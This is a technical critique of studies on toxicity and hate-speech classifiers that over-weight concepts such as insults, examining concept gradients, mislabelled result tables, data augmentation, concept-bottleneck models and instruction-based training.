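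These error rates are very low. The RoBERTa model that Dhara and Sheth trained on the same dataset missed 38% of toxic comments, compared with 3.2% here, and wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless ones, compared with 1.4% here. Since both rates are lower here, a different threshold can't explain the gap. Garg and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that their training and test comments are very similar. Two comments appear twice in the paper's lists of examples, so some texts may be in both sets. The analysis also covers only 232 errors, which may not be typical of those such classifiers make on new comments.

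The concept model, which covers the dataset's five subtypes of toxicity, began as a copy of the toxicity classifier. Garg and colleagues froze everything up to RoBERTa's eleventh layer, so further training changed only the end of the model. The concept model recognised the concepts with an average accuracy of 89.62%, compared with 81.84% for logistic regression, a linear method. Always answering "absent" would be about 72% accurate, because most comments lack most of the concepts.

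Garg and colleagues take the eight-point gap as evidence that the concepts aren't linearly separable. But the models also differ in other ways. For example, RoBERTa could adjust part of its representation to the task, which may account for some of the gap.

The concept model also detected some concepts much better than others. In the paper's results table, it found only 52% of the threats and 53% of the identity attacks. Bai and colleagues warn that a concept gradient is only as good as the concept model behind it, so the gradients for these two concepts deserve less trust.

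### Concept scores for correct and wrong predictions

Garg and colleagues tested for over-attribution by comparing average concept gradients for comments the classifier got right and comments it got wrong. They reasoned that if the classifier errs because it relies too much on a concept, the concept should score higher in the errors.

| Concept | Non-toxic, correct | Non-toxic, misclassified | Toxic, correct | Toxic, misclassified |
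|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −0.143 | −0.030 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Threat | −0.092 | −0.024 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| Sexually explicit | −0.109 | −0.021 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| Insult | −0.116 | −0.038 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Identity attack | −0.066 | −0.010 | 0.046 | 0.040 |

In the toxic columns, only obscene and threat score higher in the errors than in correct predictions, by 30% and 40%. Insult scores 28% lower. In the non-toxic columns, the effect of each of the five concepts in the errors is only 15% to 32% of its size in correct predictions. Garg and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies disproportionately on concepts like obscenity and insult, but the table gives only some support for this in the case of obscenity and none in the case of insult.

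The paper doesn't make clear what the columns contain. Its formula averages the absolute values of the concept gradients, so no average should be negative, yet half the numbers are. The table must therefore show ordinary averages, in which positive and negative values can cancel out. The signs suggest that each number refers to the class in the column heading, so that −0.116 means more insult makes the "non-toxic" label less likely.

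"Misclassified (non-toxic)" is also ambiguous. It could mean harmless comments that the classifier flagged or comments that it wrongly labelled non-toxic:

- If the heading gives the true label, the 71 false positives are in the non-toxic column, where every concept has a weaker effect than in correct predictions. This contradicts the idea that too much reliance on these concepts caused the false positives.
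- If the heading gives the classifier's label, the false positives are in the toxic column. Obscene and threat then have a stronger effect in harmless comments that the classifier flagged than in toxic comments that it caught, which is what over-attribution predicts.

Insult doesn't score higher in the errors on either reading. Each average for the errors comes from only 71 or 161 comments, and the paper doesn't report how much the values vary, so the differences for obscene and threat could also be due to chance.

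69% of the errors are toxic comments that the classifier missed, whatever the columns mean. Garg and colleagues define over-attribution with the example of a non-toxic sentence that contains toxic words, which describes only the other 31%. A classifier might miss toxic comments because they lack an insult or obscenity, but testing this would require comparing missed comments with and without the concept.

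The activation vectors that Garg and colleagues calculated for comparison give partly different results. In the toxic columns, four of the five concepts score higher in the errors, again with insult as the exception. In the misclassified non-toxic column, obscene and sexually explicit have positive scores instead of negative ones. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' linear assumption. That is plausible, but the unexpected signs could still be correct. Removing the obscenities from these comments would show which method predicted the change correctly.

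### Concept names that don't match

The paper's tables also label the concepts inconsistently. An appendix gives test results for each concept, from which one can calculate the share of the 10,000 test comments that contain it. These shares should be close to those in the training set, since both sets are half toxic and come from the same source. With sets this large, random differences should rarely exceed one percentage point.

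| Name in the appendix | Share of test comments | Training share of that concept | Concept with the closest training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 49.3% | 33.3% | Insult (49.3%) |
| Insult | 33.3% | 49.3% | Obscene (33.3%) |
| Sexually explicit | 29.0% | 11.4% | Identity attack (29.0%) |
| Identity attack | 14.9% | 29.0% | Threat (15.3%) |
| Threat | 11.5% | 15.3% | Sexually explicit (11.4%) |

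The shares differ by 4 to 18 points with the names as printed, but by at most 0.4 points with the names in the last column. Most likely, the appendix lists the right numbers under the wrong names. Garg and colleagues don't mention the mismatch.

Their table of precision and recall seems to use yet another order. The concept present in 49.3% of test comments has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.99, according to the counts in the appendix. The closest match in the other table is "sexually explicit", with 0.88 and 0.98. The figures differ slightly, so they may come from different training runs.

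The concept gradients could have the right names, the names from the appendix or those from the precision table. This matters most for insult:

| Names used for the concept gradients | Row that is really insult | Toxic, correct | Toxic, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct names | Insult | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| As in the appendix | Obscene | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| As in the precision table | Sexually explicit | 0.055 | 0.020 |

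If the appendix has the names right, insult does score higher in the errors, and obscenity doesn't. The paper's example sentences are slight evidence that the name "insult" is correct. Nearly all of the ten sentences printed for this concept contain an insult such as "moron" or "buffoon", and hardly any contain an obscenity. But most of the sentences printed under "obscene" are also insults, and four comments appear under both names, so only the code could settle which names are right.

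### Finding words with a language model

Garg and colleagues next looked for the words that caused the 232 errors:

1. They gave a language model each misclassified comment with the wrong label and asked for the individual words responsible.
2. They removed duplicates and common words such as "the", which left 786 words.
3. They had the language model sort the words into groups by similarity and toxicity. It made eight groups, and the researchers kept the five that they considered most relevant. They call each group a targeted lexicon set.
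4. For each set, they collected all the sentences containing any of its words and averaged the size of the concept gradients.

The last step gives the Word-Concept Alignment (WCA) score:

WCA = sum of |CG| over all sentences with words from the set ÷ number of these sentences

Each of the five word sets gets one score per concept and occurs in between 397 and 2,028 sentences. Insult scored highest for the first set, and insult and obscenity scored highest for the others. Threat came third for a set with many words about threats, and identity attack came third for another.

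The language model saw only the text and the label, not how the classifier reached its decision, so its answer is a guess about which words look responsible. A simple check would be to delete those words and see whether the label changes, or to ask the language model the same question about comments the classifier got right. If it named similar words for those comments, the list would describe toxic comments in general.

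The lists are harder to interpret because they combine false positives with many false negatives. The prompt asked for words responsible for the mistake, and "idiot" would be a sensible answer for a false positive. It would usually be wrong for a false negative, because when a classifier misses a comment containing "idiot", the word probably pushed the score towards the correct label and something else outweighed it.

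Garg and colleagues interpret a high WCA score as a sign that the words cause errors through over-attribution. But the score is an average over all sentences containing the words, and the classifier gets most of these right, so the gradients in the misclassified sentences have little effect on the score. Suppose the classifier misclassifies two of 100 sentences containing the word "idiot". If the concept gradient has a size of 0.10 in the 98 correct cases and 0.30 in the two errors, the score is 0.104. If the gradient is instead zero in the two errors, the score is 0.098.

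Taking absolute values adds to the problem, because a sentence in which the concept has a strong effect in the expected direction raises the score as much as one in which the effect is a mistake. In the table of concept gradients, the largest values belong to harmless comments that the classifier got right. Any such comments that contain words from the list will raise the WCA score.

Insult and obscenity also have the highest scores for almost every set, whatever its words. This could mean that the classifier responds strongly to both concepts, or that insults accompany many kinds of toxic language, as Garg and colleagues suggest. In one of their examples, a commenter calls a burglary "a clear threat to the family" and then calls another commenter an idiot. The comment contains the word "threat" but threatens nobody, and the insult is unrelated to that word. The units of the concept scores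 could also make the same concepts score highest in every set. Comparing each set with sentences that contain none of its words would show whether the words affect the scores.

For the first set, Garg and colleagues suggest that the classifier failed on these words because it saw them so often in training. They count 923 training comments with words from this set, or 2.6% of the 36,000. The labels on these comments matter more than how often the words occur, but they don't report how many of the 923 are toxic.

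### The same analysis on hate speech

Garg and colleagues repeated the analysis on HateXplain, using only the posts labelled "hateful" or "normal". Their concepts were race, religion and gender.

| Concept | Non-hate, correct | Non-hate, misclassified | Hate, correct | Hate, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| Religion | −0.078 | −0.046 | 0.208 | 0.277 |
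| Gender | −0.030 | −0.008 | 0.004 | 0.021 |

Religion scores 33% higher in the misclassified hate column than in the correct one. If the misclassified column contains harmless posts that the classifier called hateful, the higher score is consistent with a classifier that reacts too strongly to religion. Garg and colleagues instead cite the −0.046 in the non-hate column as the sign of over-attribution, although it is smaller in magnitude than the corresponding value for correct predictions.

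Race has positive values in all four columns. If the numbers again refer to the class in the heading, more of the concept makes a normal post look more normal to the classifier and a hateful post look more hateful. The classifier may have learned to combine race with context, or the concept model may be unreliable.

A mere mention of a religion, like other mentions of groups, should have a weight close to zero, so a large positive effect is suspicious even without a baseline. That argument fails if the concept model has learned to recognise attacks on religious groups, which are real evidence of hate. The paper doesn't report how many errors the averages come from. The lexicon sets for these posts are small, and one of the three occurs in a single sentence.

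### Why errors and correct predictions can look the same

Even with clear labels and larger samples, comparing concept gradients in errors and correct predictions may not reveal over-weighting. In a classifier that adds up log-odds, an insult adds the same amount to the score of every comment it appears in. The concept gradient is therefore the same whether the classifier correctly flags a hostile insult or mistakenly flags a harmless one.

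On the probability scale, the gradients do differ, but for a reason unrelated to over-weighting. A small change in log-odds changes the probability p by p(1−p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so gradients are largest for comments with p near 0.5. Errors are also most common there if the threshold is 0.5.

The table applies this to two comments from the worked example that contain an insult. One is abusive and has contextual evidence of +3.0. The other is harmless but has contextual evidence of +1.0, so both classifiers flag it by mistake.

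| Classifier and comment | Score | Gradient, log-odds | Gradient, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight, abusive comment | 0.95 | 2.20 | 0.10 |
| Correct weight, harmless comment | 0.73 | 2.20 | 0.43 |
| Excess weight, abusive comment | 0.995 | 5.60 | 0.03 |
| Excess weight, harmless comment | 0.96 | 5.60 | 0.19 |

In log-odds, each classifier's gradient is the same for the error and the correct prediction. In probabilities, the gradient is much larger for the error in both classifiers, including the one with the correct weight. For the same comment, the classifier with the excess weight has the smaller probability gradient, because its scores are closer to 1. Only comparing 5.60 with 2.20, the value from the true labels, reveals the fault.

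Real networks don't simply add up evidence, so their gradients can vary with context even in log-odds. A concept might really have more influence in the comments that a classifier gets wrong. Researchers could check for this by calculating gradients in log-odds and comparing errors with correct predictions that have similar scores. They would still need true labels to tell whether the extra influence is too much, since an insult may deserve more weight in some contexts than in others.

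### Small changes and whole insults

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but an insult is usually either present or absent. Bai and colleagues say that predicting the effect of a larger change requires making that change. In a non-linear classifier, that effect can differ greatly from the gradient's estimate.

Suppose a classifier ignores insults below a certain strength and treats all stronger ones alike. As the insult score c rises from 0 to 1, the log-odds of abuse rise by 5.60, almost all of it near the middle:

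Log-odds added = 5.60 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(c − 0.5)))

For a clear insult, with c = 1, the concept gradient is 0.005. Making the insult slightly stronger or weaker has almost no effect, but removing it lowers the log-odds by 5.60. A researcher who looked only at gradients for clear insults would conclude that the classifier ignores them. At c = 0.5, where it is unclear whether the comment contains an insult, the gradient is 28. Integrating the gradient from c = 0 to c = 1 would give the correct total of 5.60, but the intermediate representations may not correspond to any real comment.

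Another option is to build the concepts into the classifier so that researchers can change them directly. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) does this in a toxicity classifier that also predicts the five subtypes. An ordinary version of the same language model classified comments better, although the difference was moderate for the main toxicity label. Changing a concept in such a classifier shows how much the classifier relies on that concept, but not how much it should rely on it.

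For an ordinary classifier, concept gradients may be most useful for choosing which comments to examine. They take little compute once the concept model exists, so a team could calculate them for 100,000 comments and pick a few hundred across the whole range of values. The team could then edit these comments and have people label both versions to find out whether the classifier gives insults too much weight in them. The sample should include clear insults with gradients near zero, because the gradient may be small exactly where the insult decides the label.

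## Changing the training data or the model

If a skewed training set caused the excess weight, balancing the set and retraining the classifier should reduce it. Retraining therefore also tests whether the skew was the cause. A team can fill a gap in the data, retrain the same model and measure the concept weight again on the same texts. If the weight stays high, either the cause lies elsewhere or the team filled the wrong gap.

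### Adding toxic sentences without the listed words

Garg and colleagues ran a test of this kind using the word lists they had drawn from their classifier's errors. They trained a classifier on 4,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and tested it on 200 comments from Surge AI's dataset. Then they had a language model write 1,000 toxic sentences containing no words from the first list, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier. They wanted to see whether it would still rely too much on toxic concepts after training on toxicity expressed in other words.

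| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments missed | 9 of 96 | 9 of 96 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 9 of 104 | 15 of 104 |
| F1 on the 200 comments | 90.98 | 87.99 |
| F1 in cross-validation | 85.60 | 84.37 |

The false-positive rate rose from 8.7% to 14.4%, and the classifier caught no more toxic comments than before. The paper's table shows the overall number of misclassifications rising from 18 to 24, although the paper says the extra sentences helped to reduce it.

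With only 200 test comments, the rise could be due to chance. Garg and colleagues mention three harmless comments that the classifier apparently got wrong before retraining and right afterwards. For the total to rise by six, at least nine others must have gone from right to wrong. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. The drop in cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, is also small.

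The generated sentences may have caused the classifier to put too much weight on the word "you". Nine of the ten examples in the paper contain it, including "Can you please stop spreading misinformation and lies?", which many annotators would probably not call toxic. Yue and Vance found that language models already flag harmless comments with "you" too often, and training on a thousand toxic sentences like these could lead a classifier to make the same error. Counting the uses of "you" in the newly flagged comments would be a quick way to check.

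Garg and colleagues conclude that over-attribution persisted, but they report no concept gradients for the retrained classifier. Their only evidence is the error counts.

### What the extra sentences change

These sentences were unlikely to help with false positives, as the following arithmetic shows. Suppose a word occurs in 1,200 of the 2,000 toxic training comments and 200 of the 2,000 harmless ones. The table shows what a classifier would learn from the word alone.

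| Training data | P(toxic, given the word) | P(toxic, without the word) | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4,000 comments | 0.86 | 0.31 | 2.60 |
| With 1,000 toxic comments without the word | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| With 1,000 harmless comments with the word | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The extra toxic comments lower the word's weight only by raising the score of every comment that lacks the word. Harmless comments with the word score as high as before, and harmless comments without it are now more likely to be flagged, which fits the extra false positives in Garg and colleagues' test. The classifier should also have caught more toxic comments without the word. It didn't, perhaps because the toxic comments it missed were unlike the generated ones.

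If the training set lacks toxic examples without the concept, it is still right to add them. In the worked example with 10,000 comments, the team had left out 450 harmless comments with an insult and 600 abusive ones without one. The next table shows how the scores change for the complaint about the referee and the sneer about leaving the thinking to others when the team puts the missing comments back. The threshold is 0.5.

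| Comments put back | Concept weight | Quoted insult (harmless) | Implicit abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 0.69, flagged | 0.31, missed |
| 600 abusive, no insult | 4.50 | 0.69, flagged | 0.57, caught |
| 450 harmless, with an insult | 3.30 | 0.18, passed | 0.31, missed |
| Both | 2.20 | 0.18, passed | 0.57, caught |

Each addition corrects only one of the two errors, so a team should find out which comments are missing before it adds any. Garg and colleagues chose their training comments to be half toxic and half harmless. If they picked at random within each class, the even split didn't change any concept weight, and the 1,000 sentences introduced a skew where there had been none.

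### Adding harmless examples with the concept

Garg and colleagues considered adding harmless sentences containing the listed words but rejected the idea. They argue that explicit toxic words "inherently contribute to toxicity", and that if natural datasets contained harmless sentences with such words, the model would need no improvement.

Their own test set contains such sentences, including the harmless comments "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team" and one about "a dice hammer that is so fucking cool I definitely need one". Their definition of over-attribution also allows for them. The second part of the argument leaves out how many such sentences there are. The training set in the worked example contains 50 harmless comments with an insult, and the classifier still learns far too large a weight because the set should contain 500.

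Dixon, Li and colleagues already used this kind of augmentation in 2018, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, which Garg and colleagues cite among earlier work on data augmentation.

How many harmless examples a team should add depends on p, the share of texts with the concept that are toxic on the platform itself:

Harmless examples to add = toxic examples with the concept × (1 − p)/p − harmless examples already there

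If 70% of the platform's comments with the word are toxic, the training set above needs 1,200 × 0.3/0.7 − 200 = 314 more harmless comments with it. Adding 1,000 would make the classifier start from log-odds of 0 for a comment with the word, instead of the correct 0.85. A toxic comment with the word and slightly reassuring context, which lowers the log-odds by 0.3, would then score 0.43 instead of 0.63 and be classified as harmless.

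Even with the right number of harmless examples in the training data, the classifier will miss some abuse. Suppose it can tell hostile contexts from mild ones and is applied to the same 10,000 comments with a threshold of 0.5. With the excess weight, it flags all 1,000 comments that contain an insult, of which 500 are harmless. With the harmless examples put back, it flags only the 500 comments with an insult in a hostile context, of which 100 are harmless. It makes 400 fewer wrong flags but now misses 100 abusive comments in which an insult appears in a mild context. A platform may well accept that trade-off, but it should know about it beforehand. In both cases, the classifier misses the 900 abusive comments without an insult.

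### Discarding, generating and masking

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of changing the training data, using reviews instead of toxic comments. They measured the result with Bias@C, which shows how strongly a concept such as food or music pushes a classifier towards one label. They chose the eight concepts with an original Bias@C above 1 and retrained DistilBERT for each concept on three versions of the data:

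- **Discarding:** They removed reviews until the labels were balanced among those with the concept.
- **Generating:** They took reviews without the concept that had the scarcer label and had ChatGPT add the concept without changing the sentiment. To a disappointed review of a zoo, it added a sentence about a small café with limited choices.
- **Masking:** They replaced the ten words most associated with the concept with a blank symbol.

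The second column of figures below excludes "music", for a reason explained later. That column and the accuracy averages for discarding and masking were calculated from the paper's table.

| Training data | Average size of Bias@C | Without "music" | Accuracy on reviews with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 3.87 | 79.2% |
| Words masked | 4.41 | 3.85 | 79.6% |
| Reviews discarded | 3.43 | 2.78 | 79.4% |
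| Generated reviews added | 2.74 | 2.55 | 80.4% |

Generated reviews did best on both measures. (For discarding, the paper's text gives 3.43, but the values in its table average 3.39.) Much of the advantage of generated reviews over discarding comes from the concept of music in film reviews, where Bias@C fell from 12.07 to 4.05 with generated reviews and to 7.71 with discarding.

The original value of 12.07 was probably high by chance, since it also fell to about 8 after masking and in the deliberately skewed data. Choosing concepts for their high bias has the same effect on a smaller scale, since some of them will appear less biased after any retraining. With music excluded, masking made almost no difference, and discarding worked nearly as well as generating.

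Balancing reduced the bias on average, which suggests that skewed data caused part of it. But for style in shoe reviews, Bias@C was 11.56 with the original data, 9.79 after discarding and 9.16 with generated reviews, so most of that bias must have another source. It may come from DistilBERT's earlier training on general text, or reviews that mention style may differ from the others in ways that balancing the labels doesn't remove. For colour, all three methods increased the bias, though it was only 1.38 to begin with.

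Zhou and colleagues were right to aim for equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, because food shouldn't affect a rating. An insult is evidence of abuse, so a team that uses these methods for insults needs a different target. If 80% of a platform's comments with an insult are abusive, balancing them would lower their log-odds of abuse from 1.39 to 0, and the classifier would miss abuse. Discarding comments to balance the data would also remove abusive examples, which are usually scarce.

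Generating harmless training comments is easier with profanity than with insults. A language model can turn "What a goal!" into "What a fucking goal!" and leave it harmless. A friendly insult depends on a friendship that a single comment rarely shows. If the model writes a comment that readers would find hostile and the team labels it harmless, the classifier learns to allow that kind of abuse, so people have to check at least a sample of the generated comments.

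### Classifiers that predict concepts first

The remedies so far leave the concept weight hidden inside the classifier. A concept bottleneck makes it visible. The classifier first gives the text a score for each concept and then calculates the label from these scores alone. In the simplest version:

Log-odds of "toxic" = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Here c₁ could be the insult score, w₁ its weight and b the starting value for a comment with none of the concepts. Anyone can read w₁ and change it without retraining.

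However, changing only w₁ can cause missed abuse. The classifier with the excess weight starts from −3.30 and adds 5.60 for an insult. If a team lowers only this weight, to the correct 2.20, a comment with an insult totals −1.10, which gives a score of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.50. The team also has to raise the starting value to −2.20, which it can work out only from labelled comments.

In classical versions, people choose the concepts and label examples of each. *Gated Concept Adapters* avoids this work by letting training find the concepts. At every layer of ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, a small module turns the representation of each word into 40 numbers, which serve as the concepts. A gate between 0 and 1 can mute each number. The classifier then combines the numbers over the whole comment and over the layers. A concept's contribution to a label is:

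Contribution = weight of the layer × value of the concept × weight of the concept for the label

The researchers trained this classifier on 1.44 million news comments and tested it on about 180,000. They report averages over five training runs:

| Measure | Ordinary ModernBERT | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for toxicity | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| Average F1 for toxicity and five subtypes | 0.594 | 0.579 |

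The toxicity score falls by less than one point, and the average over all six labels falls by about twice as much. These figures don't separate missed comments from wrong flags. In an experiment on emotions, the same method lowered F1 by about 12 points on emotions with fewer than 100 test examples and by 3 points on the most frequent ones. If toxicity followed that pattern, scores would fall most for rare kinds such as threats.

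The same experiment on emotions suggests that a team with an existing classifier could add concept modules to it instead of retraining it. When the researchers froze a trained model and then added the modules, average F1 was 0.509, compared with 0.523 for the ordinary model and 0.459 for one trained with concepts from the start. They didn't try this on toxicity.

### Are the readable weights the ones that decide?

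To test whether the label depends on the concepts, the researchers took toxic comments that the classifier had correctly flagged and zeroed the concepts that contributed most. The toxicity probability fell by 0.35 on average. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it by only 0.003.

The label clearly depends on these numbers, as expected, because the last stage has no other input. The contrast with random removal is also less impressive than it looks, because ten concepts carry 96% of the total activation and a random choice mostly removes numbers that were already close to zero. In the experiment on emotions, a version trained without the terms that keep the concepts distinct showed a larger gap between targeted and random removal (0.37 compared with 0.28). *Gated Concept Adapters* cautions that a large gap doesn't prove that each number stands for a clean concept.

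It is also hard to know which concept a number stands for. Two language models propose a name for each concept from the words and examples that activate it, and a third picks one. In an automated audit, 62 of 100 concept names from the toxicity classifier met the strict standard. One rejected name included "negative moral character", although several of the examples were expressions of thanks. Lowering a concept's weight because of its name might therefore change something quite different from what the name describes.

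Even if a concept is named correctly, the excess weight may lie in a part of the classifier that nobody can read, because the concept values come from the full language model after it has processed the whole comment. For example, the classifier gave the harmless comment "What a load of rubbish!" a toxicity score of 0.93, mainly because of concepts for negative or dismissive language. If such a concept reacts too strongly to "rubbish", its weight for the toxicity label may still be reasonable. Lowering that weight would reduce this comment's score, but it could also reduce the scores of dismissive comments that are toxic.

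In one experiment, the researchers altered the concept weights to make the classifier react less to mentions of identity groups. They froze the classifier and trained only a multiplier for each concept weight and a small correction to each label's starting value. Swapping one identity term for another in a comment then changed the log-odds of toxicity by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45.

They also measured how often the classifier ranked a pair of comments, one toxic and one harmless, in the wrong order:

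| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment mentions a group, toxic one does not | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| Toxic comment mentions a group, harmless one does not | 3.0% | 4.9% |

The second row shows that toxic comments that mention a group now rank lower relative to harmless ones, so at a given threshold the classifier may miss more attacks on these groups. F1 for toxicity also fell, from 0.708 to 0.698. Identity is easier to correct for than insults, because the right weight on identity is about zero, while a team would first have to estimate the right weight on insults.

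### Teaching a model to judge the speaker's stance

A team that uses a language model can describe the fault to it in words. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, did this during training. In one instruction, they told the model that insulting words and profanity don't by themselves make a comment toxic, and that it has to consider whether the speaker endorses or criticises the insulting content. They paired this with the opposite instruction, to treat such words as toxic whatever the speaker's stance.

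The model sees each training comment three times: without an instruction, with the good instruction and with the bad one. Each version has a loss, which measures how far the model is from the correct label. Training minimises:

Loss = L₀ + λ(L₊ − 0.1 × L₋)

L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses for the three versions, and λ sets how much the instructions count. The minus sign rewards the model for getting the label wrong under the bad instruction, which should teach it that ignoring the speaker's stance leads to mistakes. At test time, the model gets no instruction.

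Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 19,000 comments from Jigsaw's data that mention gender groups. They also tried four other pairs of instructions. The table gives the results.

| Training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.761 |
| Three versions, minus sign changed to plus | 0.833 |
| Judge the context, not words for gender | 0.864 |
| Insults and attacks on people are toxic | 0.852 |
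| Judge the speaker's stance | 0.847 |
| Look only for identity stereotypes | 0.827 |
| Look only at whether the offensive content is quoted | 0.820 |

The stance instruction raised macro-F1 by 8.6 points over ordinary training, but its content may have contributed little to the gain. The instruction that insults and attacks are toxic doesn't mention stance, and it raised macro-F1 slightly more. In the second row, where the model learned to give the correct label even under the bad instruction, macro-F1 still rose by 7.2 points. That row used the pair of instructions about context and gender, so its comparison with the stance instruction is only approximate. Much of the improvement seems to come from training on three versions of every comment. The test comments were not chosen for their insults or quotations, so these results don't show whether the model got better at telling a quoted insult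 from a real one.

Putting the instruction in front of each training comment, with no bad instruction for contrast, gave 0.728, which is worse than ordinary training. Gao and colleagues tried this only with the instruction about context and gender, and they removed the instruction for the test, though a platform would presumably leave it in the prompt. On simple arithmetic tasks, their models trained this way did better when the instruction stayed, with accuracy rising from 54% to 76% in one case.

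Gao and colleagues report only macro-F1 for the stance instruction, so it's unknown how much abuse the model misses because of it. If 150 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a model that misses 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless comments has a macro-F1 of 0.85, the same as one that misses 20 and wrongly flags 65. With the instruction about context and gender, F1 for toxic comments rose from 0.59 to 0.77, but that instruction also makes catching all toxic content a priority, which the stance instruction doesn't.

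The stance instruction could itself let through abuse in which the speaker criticises one insult while using another, as in "Only a moron would call people idiots". A model that has learned to discount insulting words when the speaker objects to them may discount both "idiots" and "moron". A challenge set for this remedy should therefore include abusive comments that condemn an insult, alongside harmless objections.
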